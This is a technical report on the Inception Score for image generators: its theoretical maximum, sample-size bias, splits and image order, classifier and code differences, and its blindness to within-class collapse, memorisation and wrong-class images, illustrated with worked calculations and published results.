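Benny and colleagues factor the Inception Score into a between-class score and a within-class score. For CIFAR-10, the between-class score compares ten average predictions, one per category, so by the argument used for $N$ it can't exceed 10. The real photographs score 11.24 overall, so their within-class score must be at least $11.24/10 \approx 1.12$. A within-class score above 1 would count as a fault in a conditional generator, but real photographs have one because the classifier's categories are finer than the dataset's.

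With a classifier trained on the ten CIFAR-10 categories, the limit would be 10, so real images could not score 11.24. The ten-digit classifier that Gallo Fernández applies to speech recordings has the same limit. A score of 9 would be close to the maximum with either classifier, but it is less than 1% of the theoretical maximum with Inception v3. A published score is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers name the classifier they used.

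Even for the original score, $K$ is slightly more than 1,000. Salimans and colleagues used a version of Inception released in December 2015. torch-fidelity's *Source code for torch_fidelity.feature_extractor_inceptionv3* loads a conversion of the same weights, and its final layer has 1,008 outputs, of which only 1,000 are ImageNet classes. According to Lightrun's *Why choose num_classes=1008 when creating the model?*, a copy of a GitHub discussion between programmers, the 1,008 outputs are left over from compatibility with an older system inside Google. One programmer there advises ignoring the extra eight, but a maintainer of a widely used FID program replies that the original Inception Score includes all 1,008. The maintainer calls this a bug and adds that anyone who wants scores comparable with earlier ones has to reproduce it.

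Other programmers have also computed the Inception Score from the layer with 1,008 outputs, and evaluation code on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, still does so.

The strict upper limit is therefore 1,008, or about 1,007 with 5,000 images per split, since 5,000 doesn't divide evenly by 1,008. The difference between 1,000 and 1,008 hardly matters in practice. It is only 0.8%, and to score above 1,000 a generator would have to make images that the network assigns to the eight outputs that correspond to no ImageNet class. A limit of 1,000 is accurate enough for the rest of this report.

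### Why realistic images stay far below 1,000

A score of 1,000 requires the classifier to be certain about every image, and classifiers are not certain about real photographs. Barratt and Sharma measured an average entropy of 1.97 bits in Inception's predictions for ImageNet's validation images, which were kept out of training. A prediction spread evenly over $2^{1.97} \approx 3.9$ classes would have the same entropy.

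Even if these photographs covered all 1,000 classes with perfect evenness, their score could be at most

$$\frac{1000}{2^{1.97}} \approx 255$$

Barratt and Sharma don't state this upper bound, but it follows from substituting the entropy they give into the formula. The same calculation gives an upper bound for each of the two other kinds of image they measured.

| Images | Average entropy (bits) | Effective classes per image | Highest possible score |
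|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation photographs | 1.97 | 3.9 | 255 |
| CIFAR-10 training photographs | 4.664 | 25 | 39 |
| Random pixels | 6.512 | 91 | 11 |

Actual scores can fall well below these ceilings. Random-pixel images presumably all get similar predictions, so their score should be close to 1. Real CIFAR-10 images score 11.24, against a ceiling of 39. If the same network produced both the score and the entropy, their average prediction covers an effective $11.24 \times 25.35 \approx 285$ ImageNet classes, far more than CIFAR-10's ten classes but well short of all the ImageNet classes.

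Barratt and Sharma wrote in 2018 that the maximum score was 1,000 and that the highest in the literature was "on the order of 10". Researchers had mostly been scoring generators trained on CIFAR-10, where the real photographs get about 11, so the hundredfold gap overstates how much better those generators could have scored.

Some of the classifier's uncertainty about real photographs is justified, because the Inception networks that Barratt and Sharma tested ranked the correct class first for only 76% to 78% of the validation images. Many ImageNet classes look alike, and many photographs contain more than one kind of object.

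Another part of the 1.97 bits probably comes from label smoothing, a softer training target that the designers of Inception v3 used. Salimans and colleagues credit them with rediscovering the technique, which also appeared in the 2016 GAN experiments. Suppose a classifier learned a target of 0.9 perfectly, giving every image 0.9 for the right class and spreading the remaining 0.1 evenly over the other 999. Its predictions would have an entropy of 1.47 bits, and a flawless generator covering all the classes evenly would score about 362. If the real network behaves roughly this way, smoothing alone could account for much of the 1.97 bits.

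The score is so low because of how the classifier spreads the leftover probability. If it put the remaining 0.1 on one similar class, such as another breed of dog, the entropy would be 0.47 bits and the flawless generator could score 722. The classifier gives the right answer with 90% confidence in both cases, so the Inception Score depends heavily on how the network distributes small probabilities among classes that nobody looking at the picture would consider.

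The ceiling of 255 applies only to photographs with that average entropy, and generated images can exceed it if the classifier's predictions for them have lower entropy on average. The score of 304.6 in *Scale as a Modality* requires an average entropy of at most about 1.7 bits, which is below Barratt and Sharma's figure for real photographs. (They measured scores of about 63 to 66 for those photographs, much lower than the ceiling, and don't explain why.) A score of 900 would require an average entropy of at most 0.15 bits, about a thirteenth of the value for real photographs. Barratt and Sharma did produce images that score above 900, but only by altering pixels specifically to make the classifier certain.

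## How sample size, splits, network weights and code change the result

A generator's Inception Score depends on how many images a researcher scores at once, the order of the images, the classifier and the code that computes the score. Some of these choices change the score by half a percent, while one can lower it from about 300 to 64.

### Why a finite sample scores too low

The standard calculation compares each image's predicted class distribution with a marginal distribution estimated from the same images, which makes the score too low on average. Suppose a generator draws cats and dogs equally often, and the classifier is always certain. The true score is 2. In a sample of two images, both show the same animal half the time, and the score is 1. Otherwise the score is 2, so the average is 1.5. No sample can score above 2 to offset the low scores.

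The estimate of the conditional entropy $H(y|x)$ is an average over images, so it is correct on average at any sample size. The estimate of $H(y)$ is the entropy of an estimated distribution $\hat p(y)$, which varies from sample to sample but averages to $p(y)$. Entropy is concave, so the average entropy of several distributions never exceeds the entropy of their average. The estimate of $H(y)$ is therefore too low on average.

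Chong and Forsyth work out the size of the error for two classes and state that the general case follows. To get the general case, write $\hat p(k) = p(k) + \eta_k$, where $\eta_k$ is the sampling error for class $k$, and expand the entropy around $p(y)$. The terms in $\eta_k$ average to zero. The terms in $\eta_k^2$ don't, because the average of $\eta_k^2$ is the variance of $p(k|x)$ across images divided by $N$. This leaves

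$$\mathbb{E}[\ln \mathrm{IS}_N] \approx \ln \mathrm{IS} - \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\mathrm{Var}_x\big[p(k|x)\big]}{p(k)}$$

with further terms that shrink like $1/N^2$. The error is therefore proportional to $1/N$, and the sum that multiplies it depends on the generator. (Taking the exponential pushes the average score up slightly, by half the variance of the logarithm. For the ImageNet generator that Chong and Forsyth tested with 5,000 images, this comes to about 0.03%.)

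The sum is easy to evaluate for a perfect generator that picks each class at random with probability $1/K$. Every $p(k|x)$ is then 0 or 1, with variance $\frac{1}{K}\big(1-\frac{1}{K}\big)$, so each class contributes $1 - \frac{1}{K}$ and the sum is $K-1$. With 1,000 classes and 5,000 images, the logarithm falls by $999/10{,}000 \approx 0.100$ and a true score of 1,000 reads about 905. With 50,000 images it reads about 990. (The $1/N^2$ terms still matter a little at 5,000 images, where an exact calculation gives about 901.)

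This loss comes entirely from chance differences in how often each class appears. In the ideal case, a researcher who requests exactly 50 images of every class and scores all 50,000 together would avoid it completely.

The formula predicts the largest loss for the ideal generator. A probability can't exceed 1, so the variance of $p(k|x)$ can't exceed $p(k)(1-p(k))$, and the sum can't exceed $K-1$. The loss is smaller when predictions are less certain. The simplified label-smoothing classifier gives the right class a probability of 0.9, and a flawless generator's true score is then about 362. The sum is about 809, so the measured score is about 334 with 5,000 images and 359 with 50,000. The 8% loss with 5,000 images is considerably larger than the 1.3% difference between the ImageNet scores of 304.6 and 308.7 in *Scale as a Modality*.

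Similar models should lose similar amounts, so their ranking may well stay the same. But Chong and Forsyth argue that a generator can score higher just because its bias is smaller, that using the same $N$ for every generator doesn't fix this, and that all comparisons with the current score are therefore unreliable. Their clearest demonstration uses FID. They trained two GANs with the same architecture, and which one looked better depended on the number of images. They show no such reversal for the Inception Score. When a researcher scores 50,000 images as one group, the leading term of the bias is at most about 1%, so it could reverse a gap of half a percent between two generators but not a gap of 10%.

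### Extrapolating to infinitely many images

If the error is proportional to $1/N$, a graph of the score against $1/N$ is a straight line, and the line's value at $1/N = 0$ is the score for an infinite sample. Chong and Forsyth turn this into a procedure:

1. Generate 50,000 images and run them through the classifier once.
2. Compute the score for 15 random subsets, with sizes spaced evenly from 5,000 to 50,000.
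3. Fit a straight line to the scores as a function of $1/N$.
4. Read off the value at zero.

They tested it by predicting the score for 100,000 images from only 50,000, using two versions of BigGAN, a large GAN, one trained on ImageNet and the other on CIFAR-10. The predictions were accurate over 50 runs, but the test was easy because the leading error term can change by only 0.5% between 50,000 and 100,000 images. Simply repeating the 50,000-image score would also have come close.

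The accuracy of the extrapolation depends mostly on the noise in the individual scores, which tilts the fitted line. Over 50 runs with 5,000 images each, the ImageNet BigGAN scored 92.96 with a standard deviation of 2.14, or 2.3%, and the CIFAR-10 version scored 8.44 with a standard deviation of 0.12. Chong and Forsyth report that the noise differs greatly between generators. The $1/N^2$ terms must also be small, which is one reason to avoid subsets below 5,000 images.

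Replacing the generator's random inputs with a Sobol sequence, a list of points that fill the input space more evenly than random ones, can reduce the noise. In one paper's tests, the best version of this method lowered the standard deviation of BigGAN's score from 2.14 to 1.64 on ImageNet and from 0.122 to 0.102 on CIFAR-10. The paper also claims that Sobol inputs always improve the score itself, but its results don't support this. On ImageNet, random inputs averaged 92.96, while the two versions of the method averaged 92.89 and 93.21. With 50 runs, each average is uncertain by about 0.2 to 0.3, so the differences could easily be chance.

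### Splits and the number after the ±

With the usual ten splits, each split contains $N = 5{,}000$ images. Barratt and Sharma object that this is too few to estimate the frequencies of 1,000 classes well. They also measured how the number of splits changes the score of 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, using PyTorch's version of Inception v3.

| Splits | Images per split | Mean score | Standard deviation |
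|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 9.915 | 0 |
| 2 | 25,000 | 9.909 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 9.893 | 0.101 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 9.867 | 0.186 |
| 20 | 2,500 | 9.814 | 0.222 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 9.665 | 0.308 |
| 100 | 500 | 9.452 | 0.382 |
| 200 | 250 | 9.088 | 0.495 |

These figures fit the $1/N$ rule closely. Reducing the split size from 5,000 images to 2,500 lowers the mean score by 0.0525. If the shortfall from the infinite-sample score doubles when $N$ halves, then the shortfall at 5,000 images is also 0.0525 and the infinite-sample score is 9.919. The rule then predicts 9.914 for 50,000 images in a single group, and the measured score is 9.915. The rule fails for very small groups. For 250 images, it predicts 8.87, but the measured score is 9.09.

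Using the standard ten splits lowers the score by only about 0.5% for CIFAR-10, compared with nearly 10% for a perfect ImageNet generator. The classifier's predictions for CIFAR-10 images have low confidence, so they vary less from image to image and the sum in the formula is small.

Another table in the same paper gives 9.737 for what appears to be the same calculation, with the same images, library and number of splits. Barratt and Sharma don't explain the difference of 0.13, which is larger than the effect of going from one split to 20.

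Researchers have sometimes used fewer than ten splits. *Object-Centric Image Generation from Layouts* (2020), a paper on generating images from sketches of where objects go, found that earlier work on the problem had used three to five. It also reports that fewer splits gave better scores for every method it compared, as the $1/N$ rule predicts. The paper used five splits for fairness, and warned that the evaluation sets in this field were far smaller than the recommended size.

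The standard deviation between splits measures how much the score varies between groups of 5,000 images, not the uncertainty of the average score. If the images are in random order, the uncertainty of a ten-group average is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$. The full method of Salimans and colleagues scored 8.09 ± 0.07, so another 50,000 images from the same trained generator would probably have scored within a few hundredths of 8.09. The deviation also depends on the number of splits. For the same images in the table, it rises from 0.19 with ten splits to 0.50 with 200, and with only two it happens to be 0.002.

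None of these figures includes the uncertainty from training. All ten groups come from one trained network, and retraining it from a different random start would produce a different generator. Suppose five training runs of one method scored between 7.8 and 8.4. Each run could still have a deviation of only 0.07 between its splits, so a reader who saw only the best run couldn't tell how much the scores varied between runs. A claim that one training method beats another therefore needs several runs of each, with the spread between runs reported.

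Papers still report the standard deviation over evaluation splits after the ±, as *Deterministic Decomposition of Stochastic Generative Dynamics* (2026) does. OpenAI's evaluation program, which many ImageNet papers use, prints only the mean, so there is no ± value to misread.

### When the images are in class order

Splitting lowers the score much more if the images are sorted by class. Many ImageNet researchers generate 50 images of the first class, then 50 of the second, and so on. If the program cuts the list into consecutive groups of 5,000, each group contains only 100 of the 1,000 classes. A generator that produces every class perfectly then scores 100 instead of 1,000.

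A short calculation gives the largest possible effect. Let $p_g(y)$ be the average prediction in group $g$, and let bars stand for averages over the groups. Then

$$\ln \mathrm{IS}_{\text{all}} = \overline{\ln \mathrm{IS}_g} + \overline{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_g(y)\,\|\,p(y)\big)}$$

The last term is the information lost by splitting, which is close to zero if the groups are random. With ten groups it can't exceed $\ln 10$, because each group supplies a tenth of the overall average. Sorting the images before splitting them can therefore lower the score by a factor of up to ten.

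Image order seems to have caused a low Inception Score reported in 2024. In *Weird/Inconsistency evaluation IS score*, ChenDRAG (2024) described testing VAR, a published ImageNet generator, with OpenAI's evaluation program. The FID roughly matched the VAR paper, but the Inception Score was 62 at one sampling setting and 64 at another, while ChenDRAG expected about 300 based on the paper. The script posted with the question generates and saves 50 images per class, one class after another. OpenAI's program splits the images into consecutive groups of 5,000, so each group would contain only 100 classes. Order doesn't affect FID because it is calculated from all the images together. Nobody in the discussion identifies image order as the cause, though one reply says that a linked fix for OpenAI's evaluation code solved the problem.

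Image order may also explain why Barratt and Sharma report a score of only 63 ± 8 for ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, when the average entropy they give, 1.97 bits, allows a score of up to 255. With that entropy, a score of 63 requires an average prediction that covers an effective $63 \times 3.9 \approx 247$ classes. The validation set has 50 photographs of each of the 1,000 classes, and the networks in the comparison classify more than three quarters of the photographs correctly, so 247 is implausibly low for the whole set.

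The score of 63 that Barratt and Sharma measured is plausible if each group contained only 100 classes. With the simplified classifier that gives 0.9 to the right class, a flawless set of images scores 362 in random order and about 60 in class order. The large standard deviation also suggests that the groups contained different classes. It is 13% of the mean, compared with the 2.3% that Chong and Forsyth found for random groups of 5,000 BigGAN images. Groups with different classes should vary this much because some sets of 100 classes are harder to tell apart than others.

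It is also easy to load photographs in class order by mistake. In the PyTorch forum discussion *Targets in DataLoader, ImageFolder is empty*, a user loaded a folder of images and found that every label was zero. The reason given was that PyTorch sorts the files by name unless shuffling is turned on, so the first images all come from the first class.

Class-sorted splits therefore probably explain the score of 63. This is an inference, because Barratt and Sharma don't say how they ordered the photographs, and no one appears to have published a check. A simple check would be to shuffle the 50,000 photographs and run the same code again. If the inference is right, the score should be several times higher.

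### Changing the classifier

Barratt and Sharma also scored the same real images with three versions of the Inception network that were about equally good at classifying ImageNet photographs.

| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet | Score of CIFAR-10 images | Score of ImageNet validation images |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow version | 75.6% | 11.24 ± 0.11 | 63.0 ± 8.3 |
| PyTorch version | 77.2% | 9.74 ± 0.15 | 63.7 ± 7.9 |
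| Keras version | 77.7% | 10.85 ± 0.18 | 65.9 ± 8.6 |

The CIFAR-10 scores differ by 1.5 points, or 15%, even though the images are the same. In the 2016 experiments, replacing virtual batch normalisation with ordinary batch normalisation lowered a GAN's score by only 0.55 points. Barratt and Sharma conclude that a change of Inception network could easily account for gains that papers present as advances.

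This result is a good reason for caution when comparing scores from different papers. It is less relevant to comparisons within one paper, where every generator is scored with the same network. Barratt and Sharma tested only real images, so their results don't show that changing the network would change which of two generators scores higher.

Barratt and Sharma attribute the differences to randomness in training, which gives each network slightly different weights. Their comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because the networks come from three software libraries, and they label the TensorFlow one Inception v2 and the others v3. The TensorFlow network's score of 11.24 for CIFAR-10 is the one Salimans and colleagues published, so it is presumably the original network, with its 1,008 outputs. To measure the effect of weights alone, a researcher would have to train one architecture several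 times with the same code and score the same images with each copy.

No single factor converts old scores from one network to another. The TensorFlow network scores CIFAR-10 images 15% higher than the PyTorch network does, but ImageNet photographs 1% lower.

### Differences between programs

Programs that load the original weights can still give different scores, partly because of the extra eight outputs and partly because of how they compute the network's last layer. For each class $k$, that layer normally computes a weighted sum of the image's 2,048 features and adds a constant $b_k$, called a bias. The 2016 code leaves out these constants. A program that includes them multiplies each class's share by $e^{b_k}$ before softmax rescales the shares to add up to 1, which makes some classes slightly more probable for every image. Programs that copy the original calculation label its output "logits_unbiased",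 where "unbiased" refers to the missing constants, not to the statistical bias of small samples.

The resizing method also affects the score, especially for CIFAR-10, whose tiny images need the most enlargement. According to torch-fidelity's documentation, the usual method, bilinear interpolation, can align the corners of the small and enlarged images in different ways, each of which gives different pixels. OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmagic.evaluation.metrics.inception_score* defaults to bicubic interpolation, which uses a larger neighbourhood of pixels. IQA-PyTorch's *Source code for pyiqa.archs.inceptionscore_arch* defaults to a mode called "legacy_tensorflow", with ten splits and the output without constants.

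Scores from one widely copied PyTorch script tend to be 5–10% lower than those from the original TensorFlow network, according to a comment in the script, which adds that published scores must come from the original. *Object-Centric Image Generation from Layouts*, however, describes the common PyTorch programs as "slightly different but close". Both could be right, since PyTorch programs don't all load the same weights.

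The torch-fidelity library exists to remove these discrepancies. Its developers rewrote TensorFlow's resizing in PyTorch, and on a CPU its output matches the original's exactly. In tests on groups of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, the library's Inception Score agreed with the original program's to within about one part in a thousand, or 0.01 points on a score of 11. FID agreed to within one part in a million. Exact agreement may be impossible, because the original network's output can vary slightly between runs on the same images.

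Version 0.4.0 of torch-fidelity, released on 17 February 2026 according to its *Changelog*, adds new measures and several newer networks to choose from. It also lets users set the numerical precision inside the network, because the developers had seen rounding problems grow with the number of images processed at once. An option to compile the network for speed carries a warning that it may make the results less precise. The library shuffles images by default, which protects against the class-order problem, but users can turn shuffling off.

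Another current library, torchmetrics, uses the network from torch-fidelity, leaves out the constants and divides the images into ten random splits. Its documentation includes an example with 100 images of random pixels, which scores 1.05 ± 0.01. The example is fine for demonstrating the commands, but with 100 real images each split would contain only ten, so the score couldn't exceed 10.

### A 2025 paper in which generated images nearly double the real score

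*AdaptaGen* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2025), a paper on adapting an image generator to new subjects from a handful of examples, shows the effect of leaving such details out. The researchers chose ten categories from each of four datasets and trained on 16 images per category. On the categories from ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet, the real images scored 1.56 and the generated ones 2.83. The researchers suggest that their generator captures the essential characteristics of the objects while reducing "noise and redundancy" in the training images.

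| Images | Scenes (Sun397) | Plant leaf diseases | Food (Food101) | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 3.26 | 3.28 | 2.43 | 1.56 |
| AdaptaGen | 3.12 | 3.13 | 2.38 | 2.83 |
| DoRA, an earlier method | 2.93 | 2.97 | 3.35 | 2.26 |

A score of 1.56 is far too low for a set of ten ImageNet classes. With the simplified classifier, ten evenly represented classes would score about 7.9. A real classifier would give a lower score, but it would give 1.56 only if it failed almost completely on photographs like those it was trained on.

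A small sample is probably not the main cause of the 1.56 score. Zhang and colleagues don't state how many images they used for the score, how many splits, or which program. If "real images" means the training images, there were 160 for each dataset, compared with perhaps 10,000 generated ones, since they generated 1,000 per category for FID. But 160 images, 16 from each category, can score well above 1.56 if they are scored as one group. The other three datasets presumably had equally few real images, yet those images score slightly higher than the generated ones.

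A better explanation is that each score is an average of scores computed separately for each category. The researchers may have done this deliberately, or by accident if they ran 160 images sorted by category through a program that uses ten consecutive splits, because each split would hold the 16 images of one category. Either way, the score would measure how much the classifier's predictions vary within a category.

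This reading fits the pattern in the table. Inception was trained on the ImageNet categories, so its predictions for real photographs of any one category should mostly agree, which gives a score near 1. Its classes don't match the leaf diseases or many of the scenes, so its predictions there would vary more. If this reading is right, the generated images' higher score on ImageNet-100 is a fault, because it means that Inception's predictions for a given object are less consistent on generated images than on real photographs. Small samples may have widened the gap, but this is also an inference, and only the researchers' code could settle it.

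The paper also reports average Inception Scores over the four datasets of 2.28 for DoRA and 2.87 for AdaptaGen, but DoRA's four scores average 2.88. The 2.28 looks like a typing error, and with the corrected average AdaptaGen has no lead in Inception Score.

### What a paper needs to state

For another researcher to compare a score with their own, the paper has to give:

- the number of images, and how many came from each class
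- the number of splits, and whether the researchers shuffled the images first
- the classifier and the exact weights, since "Inception v3" describes several different networks
- the program and its version, which usually settles the resizing method, the 1,008 outputs and the missing constants
- what the number after the ± measures, and how many times the researchers trained the generator.

Scoring the CIFAR-10 training images can catch most mistakes in the code. The original program gives these 50,000 images a score of 11.24 with ten splits. If a researcher's own program gives them 9.7, its results can't be compared with scores from the original. This check won't show whether the images in an ImageNet evaluation were still sorted by class when they were split. A researcher can detect that mistake by scoring the generated images twice, once in the order they were saved and once shuffled.

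## What the score misses within each class

Even a correctly computed Inception Score barely reflects how much the images vary within each class, because the formula uses only the classifier's predictions. Suppose a generator makes 50 varied images of each of 1,000 classes, and the classifier assigns every image a probability of 0.9 for the right class and spreads the other 0.1 evenly over the rest. The score is about 362. If we replace the 50 images of each class with 50 copies of one of them, the predictions don't change, so $H(y)$, $H(y|x)$ and the score stay the same, although the generator now produces only 1,000 different images instead of 50,000.

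The Inception Score can miss within-class collapse, in which a generator covers every class but produces nearly the same image each time for a given class. The score can't exceed the number of distinct images, but one image for each of 1,000 classes is enough to allow the maximum of 1,000. *Training Discriminative Models to Evaluate Generative Ones* (Lesort, Stoian and colleagues, 2018) points out that a generator with a single high-quality sample per class would maximise the score. *Gaussian Mixture Generative Adversarial Networks for Diverse Datasets* (Ben-Yosef and Weinshall, 2018) makes the same criticism and treats variety within classes as equally important.

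Collapse can even raise the score. In the three-class example, suppose the classifier gives the right class a probability of 0.9 for half the images of each class and 0.8 for the other half. The score is 1.79. If the generator instead repeats a single 0.9 image for each class, the score rises to 2.02.

### Dropping whole classes

The score does usually fall when a generator stops drawing some classes. Zhou and colleagues tested this with simulated predictions instead of images. They created one prediction per class, each assigning all its probability to that class, then deleted predictions at random and computed the logarithm of the score for the rest. They repeated this 1,000 times, using equal class frequencies in one version and frequencies that followed a bell curve in the other. In both versions, the score generally rose with the number of classes that remained.

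When classes are equally frequent, the score equals the number of remaining classes, so losing a class lowers it. When frequencies are unequal, losing a class can raise the score. If half the images belong to one class and the other half are spread over 999 others, the score can't exceed about 63. If the generator then stops producing the dominant class, the score can reach 999.

### Collapse in trained GANs

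Researchers need a separate measure of variety to find out whether within-class collapse affects real generators. Odena, Olah and Shlens (2016), in *Conditional Image Synthesis with Auxiliary Classifier GANs*, used multi-scale structural similarity (MS-SSIM), which compares the contrast and structure of two images at several resolutions. It runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for images that look more alike. Odena et al. averaged it over 100 random pairs of images from each class, so a high average suggests collapse. Among the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the least varied class of training photographs averaged 0.25.

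Engineers designed MS-SSIM to compare a compressed image with its original, and Odena and colleagues admit that they are "abusing" it by comparing unrelated images. They defend this use because pairs with higher values look more similar, and because real photographs measure as more varied than generated images, as expected.

Zhou and colleagues applied the same test to GANs trained on CIFAR-10. One of them, AC-GAN\*, has a discriminator that also predicts each image's class, and training rewards the generator when that prediction matches a target class. In these runs the researchers used "dynamic" labels, meaning the target was whichever class already had the highest predicted probability. The table gives the average similarity for the worst of the ten classes.

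| GAN | Inception Score | Highest class-average MS-SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GAN, no class labels | 7.04 | not reported |
| AC-GAN\* | 7.41 | 0.61 |
| AC-GAN\*, class reward cut to a tenth | 7.19 | 0.35 |
| LabelGAN, which needs no target class | 8.63 | 0.35 |
| AM-GAN, the researchers' own method | 8.83 | 0.36 |

AC-GAN\* scored above the plain GAN even though it had clearly collapsed in at least one class. The researchers attribute this to the class-predicting part of its discriminator, which trained only on real images and so never learned to penalise a generator for repeating one recognisable picture. The Inception Score does not penalise this repetition either.

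Preventing the collapse lowered the score in two cases. Cutting the class reward to a tenth lowered it from 7.41 to 7.19. Restoring a part of the original AC-GAN training that the researchers had left out also prevented the collapse, but the score fell to 6.48. The images may also have become less recognisable in both cases, because a second score, based on a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 itself, got worse too. These comparisons therefore don't isolate the effect of collapse. In other runs, with labels fixed in advance and a stronger discriminator, AC-GAN\* didn't collapse and scored 7.79. The experiments show that a collapsed GAN can outscore a plain one, but they don't show that collapse caused the higher score.

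In practice, collapse and poor image quality may often occur together, in which case the score would fall because the images are hard to classify. Odena and colleagues found some evidence of this in their ImageNet GANs. Inception classified at most 1% of images correctly in 74% of the classes with an average similarity of 0.25 or more, but exceeded 1% in 78% of the more varied classes. This association is less reassuring for later generators because they can produce one recognisable picture repeatedly.

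### Whether finer classes help

A classifier with finer classes than the dataset can pick up some within-class variety. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this is why the ImageNet classifier could be a good choice for CIFAR-10. For example, Inception distinguishes many dog breeds, so a generator that always draws the same dog may get a lower score.

The benefit of finer classes is limited. A generator with only one picture for each of CIFAR-10's ten categories can score at most 10, which is below the real images' 11.24 but above 8.91, the best GAN score that Zhou and colleagues report. The score also still misses differences that don't affect the predicted class, such as pose, background or lighting. And for a generator trained on ImageNet, the classifier's classes are the same as the dataset's, so there are no finer classes.

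Finer classes can also make predictions less certain, which lowers the score. Barratt and Sharma note that Inception spreads the probability for a CIFAR-10 cat over many breeds. This happens even if every picture shows the same cat.

### Memorised training images

A generator that stores its training images and replays them gets the same Inception Score as the real data. On CIFAR-10 that score is about 11.24, well above the GANs' scores. Barratt and Sharma therefore ask researchers to report a second measure to show that a high score doesn't come from replaying the training set.

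Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz (2020), in *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization*, used this problem to test the measures. They propose that a useful generator should at least beat a stored copy of the training set, so a benchmark should allow a generator to score better than that copy. They trained a GAN on CIFAR-10 and compared it with the memorised training images.

| Measure | GAN | Memorised training set | Which looks better |
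|---|---|---|---|
| Inception Score (higher is better) | 6.49 | 11.3 | memorised set |
| FID against unseen test images (lower is better) | 38.6 | 5.63 | memorised set |
| CNN divergence against unseen test images (lower is better) | 12.9 | 14.7 | GAN |

To compute the CNN divergence, the researchers train a new network to tell generated images from real ones. The more easily the network can do this, the higher the divergence. If a generator has memorised a limited set of images, the network can learn to recognise them, which makes the divergence higher and therefore worse.

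A second experiment measured how many images a generator would have to memorise to outscore a well-trained GAN. The researchers trained the GAN on ImageNet photographs reduced to 32×32 pixels, and expected it to produce at least about 100,000 visibly different images. They then scored larger and larger random subsets of the training photographs until one scored higher than the GAN.

| Measure | Memorised images needed to beat the GAN |
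|---|---|
| Inception Score | 32 |
| FID | 1,024 |
| CNN divergence, small network | 32,768 |
| CNN divergence, full network | more than 1 million |

Thirty-two recognisable real photographs got a higher Inception Score than a GAN with thousands of times more variety. A set of 32 images can't score above 32, so the GAN must have scored lower than that. A generator with a much higher score would be harder to beat this way.

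Gulrajani and colleagues also explain why any measure that needs only a small sample must have this weakness. Suppose a measure is accurate with $m$ generated images, and a generator has memorised $m^2$ good ones. A random sample of $m$ memorised images contains no repeats about 60% of the time, so it usually looks like a sample from a generator with unlimited variety. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, $m$ is about 224. A measure that can penalise memorisation therefore has to use far more generated images than that, and the CNN divergence used 25 million. A large sample isn't enough by itself, though, since the Inception Score failed the test with 50,000 images.

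The CNN divergence may favour GANs because its network resembles a GAN's discriminator. On CIFAR-10, a GAN scored 12.97, better than the memorised training set at 14.62, while two generators of other kinds scored worse, at 16.17 and 18.11. The result can also depend on the software used to train the network.

How much memorisation matters depends on the purpose of the score. Gulrajani and colleagues distinguish between evaluating existing models and setting a benchmark for researchers to aim at. Memorisation is a greater risk with a benchmark, because researchers may end up with whatever raises the score. A simple check for copies is to find the most similar training image for each generated one. Odena and colleagues did this for their GAN and found no copies, but they compared images pixel by pixel, which could miss a copy shifted slightly to one side.

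### Images of the wrong class

A conditional generator can also fail by drawing the wrong class. The Inception Score's formula doesn't include the requested labels, so rearranging them leaves the score unchanged.

The factorisation by Benny and colleagues separates the effect of the request from the rest of the score. It follows from the chain rule of mutual information, which splits the information that two quantities together give about a third. Let $c$ be the requested class, $x$ the image and $y$ the predicted label. The chain rule can start with either the image or the request:

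$$
\begin{aligned}
I(x,c;y) &= I(x;y) + I(c;y\,|\,x) \\
&= I(c;y) + I(x;y\,|\,c)
\end{aligned}
$$

The classifier receives only the image. Once the image is known, the request therefore gives no further information about the predicted label, and $I(c;y\,|\,x) = 0$. Setting the two lines equal gives

$$I(x;y) = I(c;y) + I(x;y\,|\,c)$$

and taking exponentials gives

$$\mathrm{IS} = \underbrace{e^{I(c;y)}}_{\mathrm{BCIS}} \times \underbrace{e^{I(x;y|c)}}_{\mathrm{WCIS}}$$

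The between-class score (BCIS) measures how much the predicted label depends on the requested class. The within-class score (WCIS) measures how much the predictions vary among images requested for the same class.

Benny and colleagues checked this on real images of handwritten digits by shuffling the labels of a growing share of them. The Inception Score and FID stayed constant, while BCIS fell and WCIS rose. They also damaged the images with noise, blur and other distortions, and BCIS fell faster than the Inception Score. The classifier's predictions for images of the same digit had become less consistent, which raised WCIS and partly offset the fall in the Inception Score.

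They then compared four GANs on CIFAR-10, using a classifier trained on its ten categories. Twenty people who knew the field graded how well the images matched the requested class on a scale from 1 to 10, without knowing which GAN they were judging.

| Images | IS | BCIS | WCIS | Correct class according to the classifier | Human grade for class match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 8.45 | 7.41 | 1.14 | 91.2% | – |
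| CGAN | 7.10 | 5.78 | 1.22 | 69.5% | 7.0 |
| ACGAN | 7.01 | 6.36 | 1.10 | 75.4% | 8.0 |
| SGAN | 6.84 | 2.71 | 2.52 | 11.3% | 2.5 |
| InfoGAN | 6.52 | 3.25 | 2.01 | 65.7% | 4.2 |

SGAN scores only 4% below CGAN on the Inception Score, but it drew the requested class about as often as random guessing would. This failure is easy to detect, because SGAN's original design had no way to request a class and Benny and colleagues added one. BCIS, unlike the Inception Score, ranks the four GANs in the same order as the human grades. So does simple classification accuracy, although it makes InfoGAN look much closer to CGAN than the human graders judged it to be.

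The Inception Score and its two factors cannot detect within-class collapse. If a generator repeats one picture per class, the predictions within each class are identical and WCIS is exactly 1, its ideal value. Benny and colleagues therefore left all three measures out of their simulation of collapse.

### Training a classifier on the generated images

Training a classifier on generated images instead of real ones should reveal both wrong labels and a lack of variety. A classifier trained on one picture of a balloon, however realistic, should do badly on other balloons. Ravuri and Vinyals (2019) ran this test on ImageNet in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*. They replaced every training photograph with a generated image of the same class, trained a new classifier on the generated images, and measured its accuracy on real photographs.

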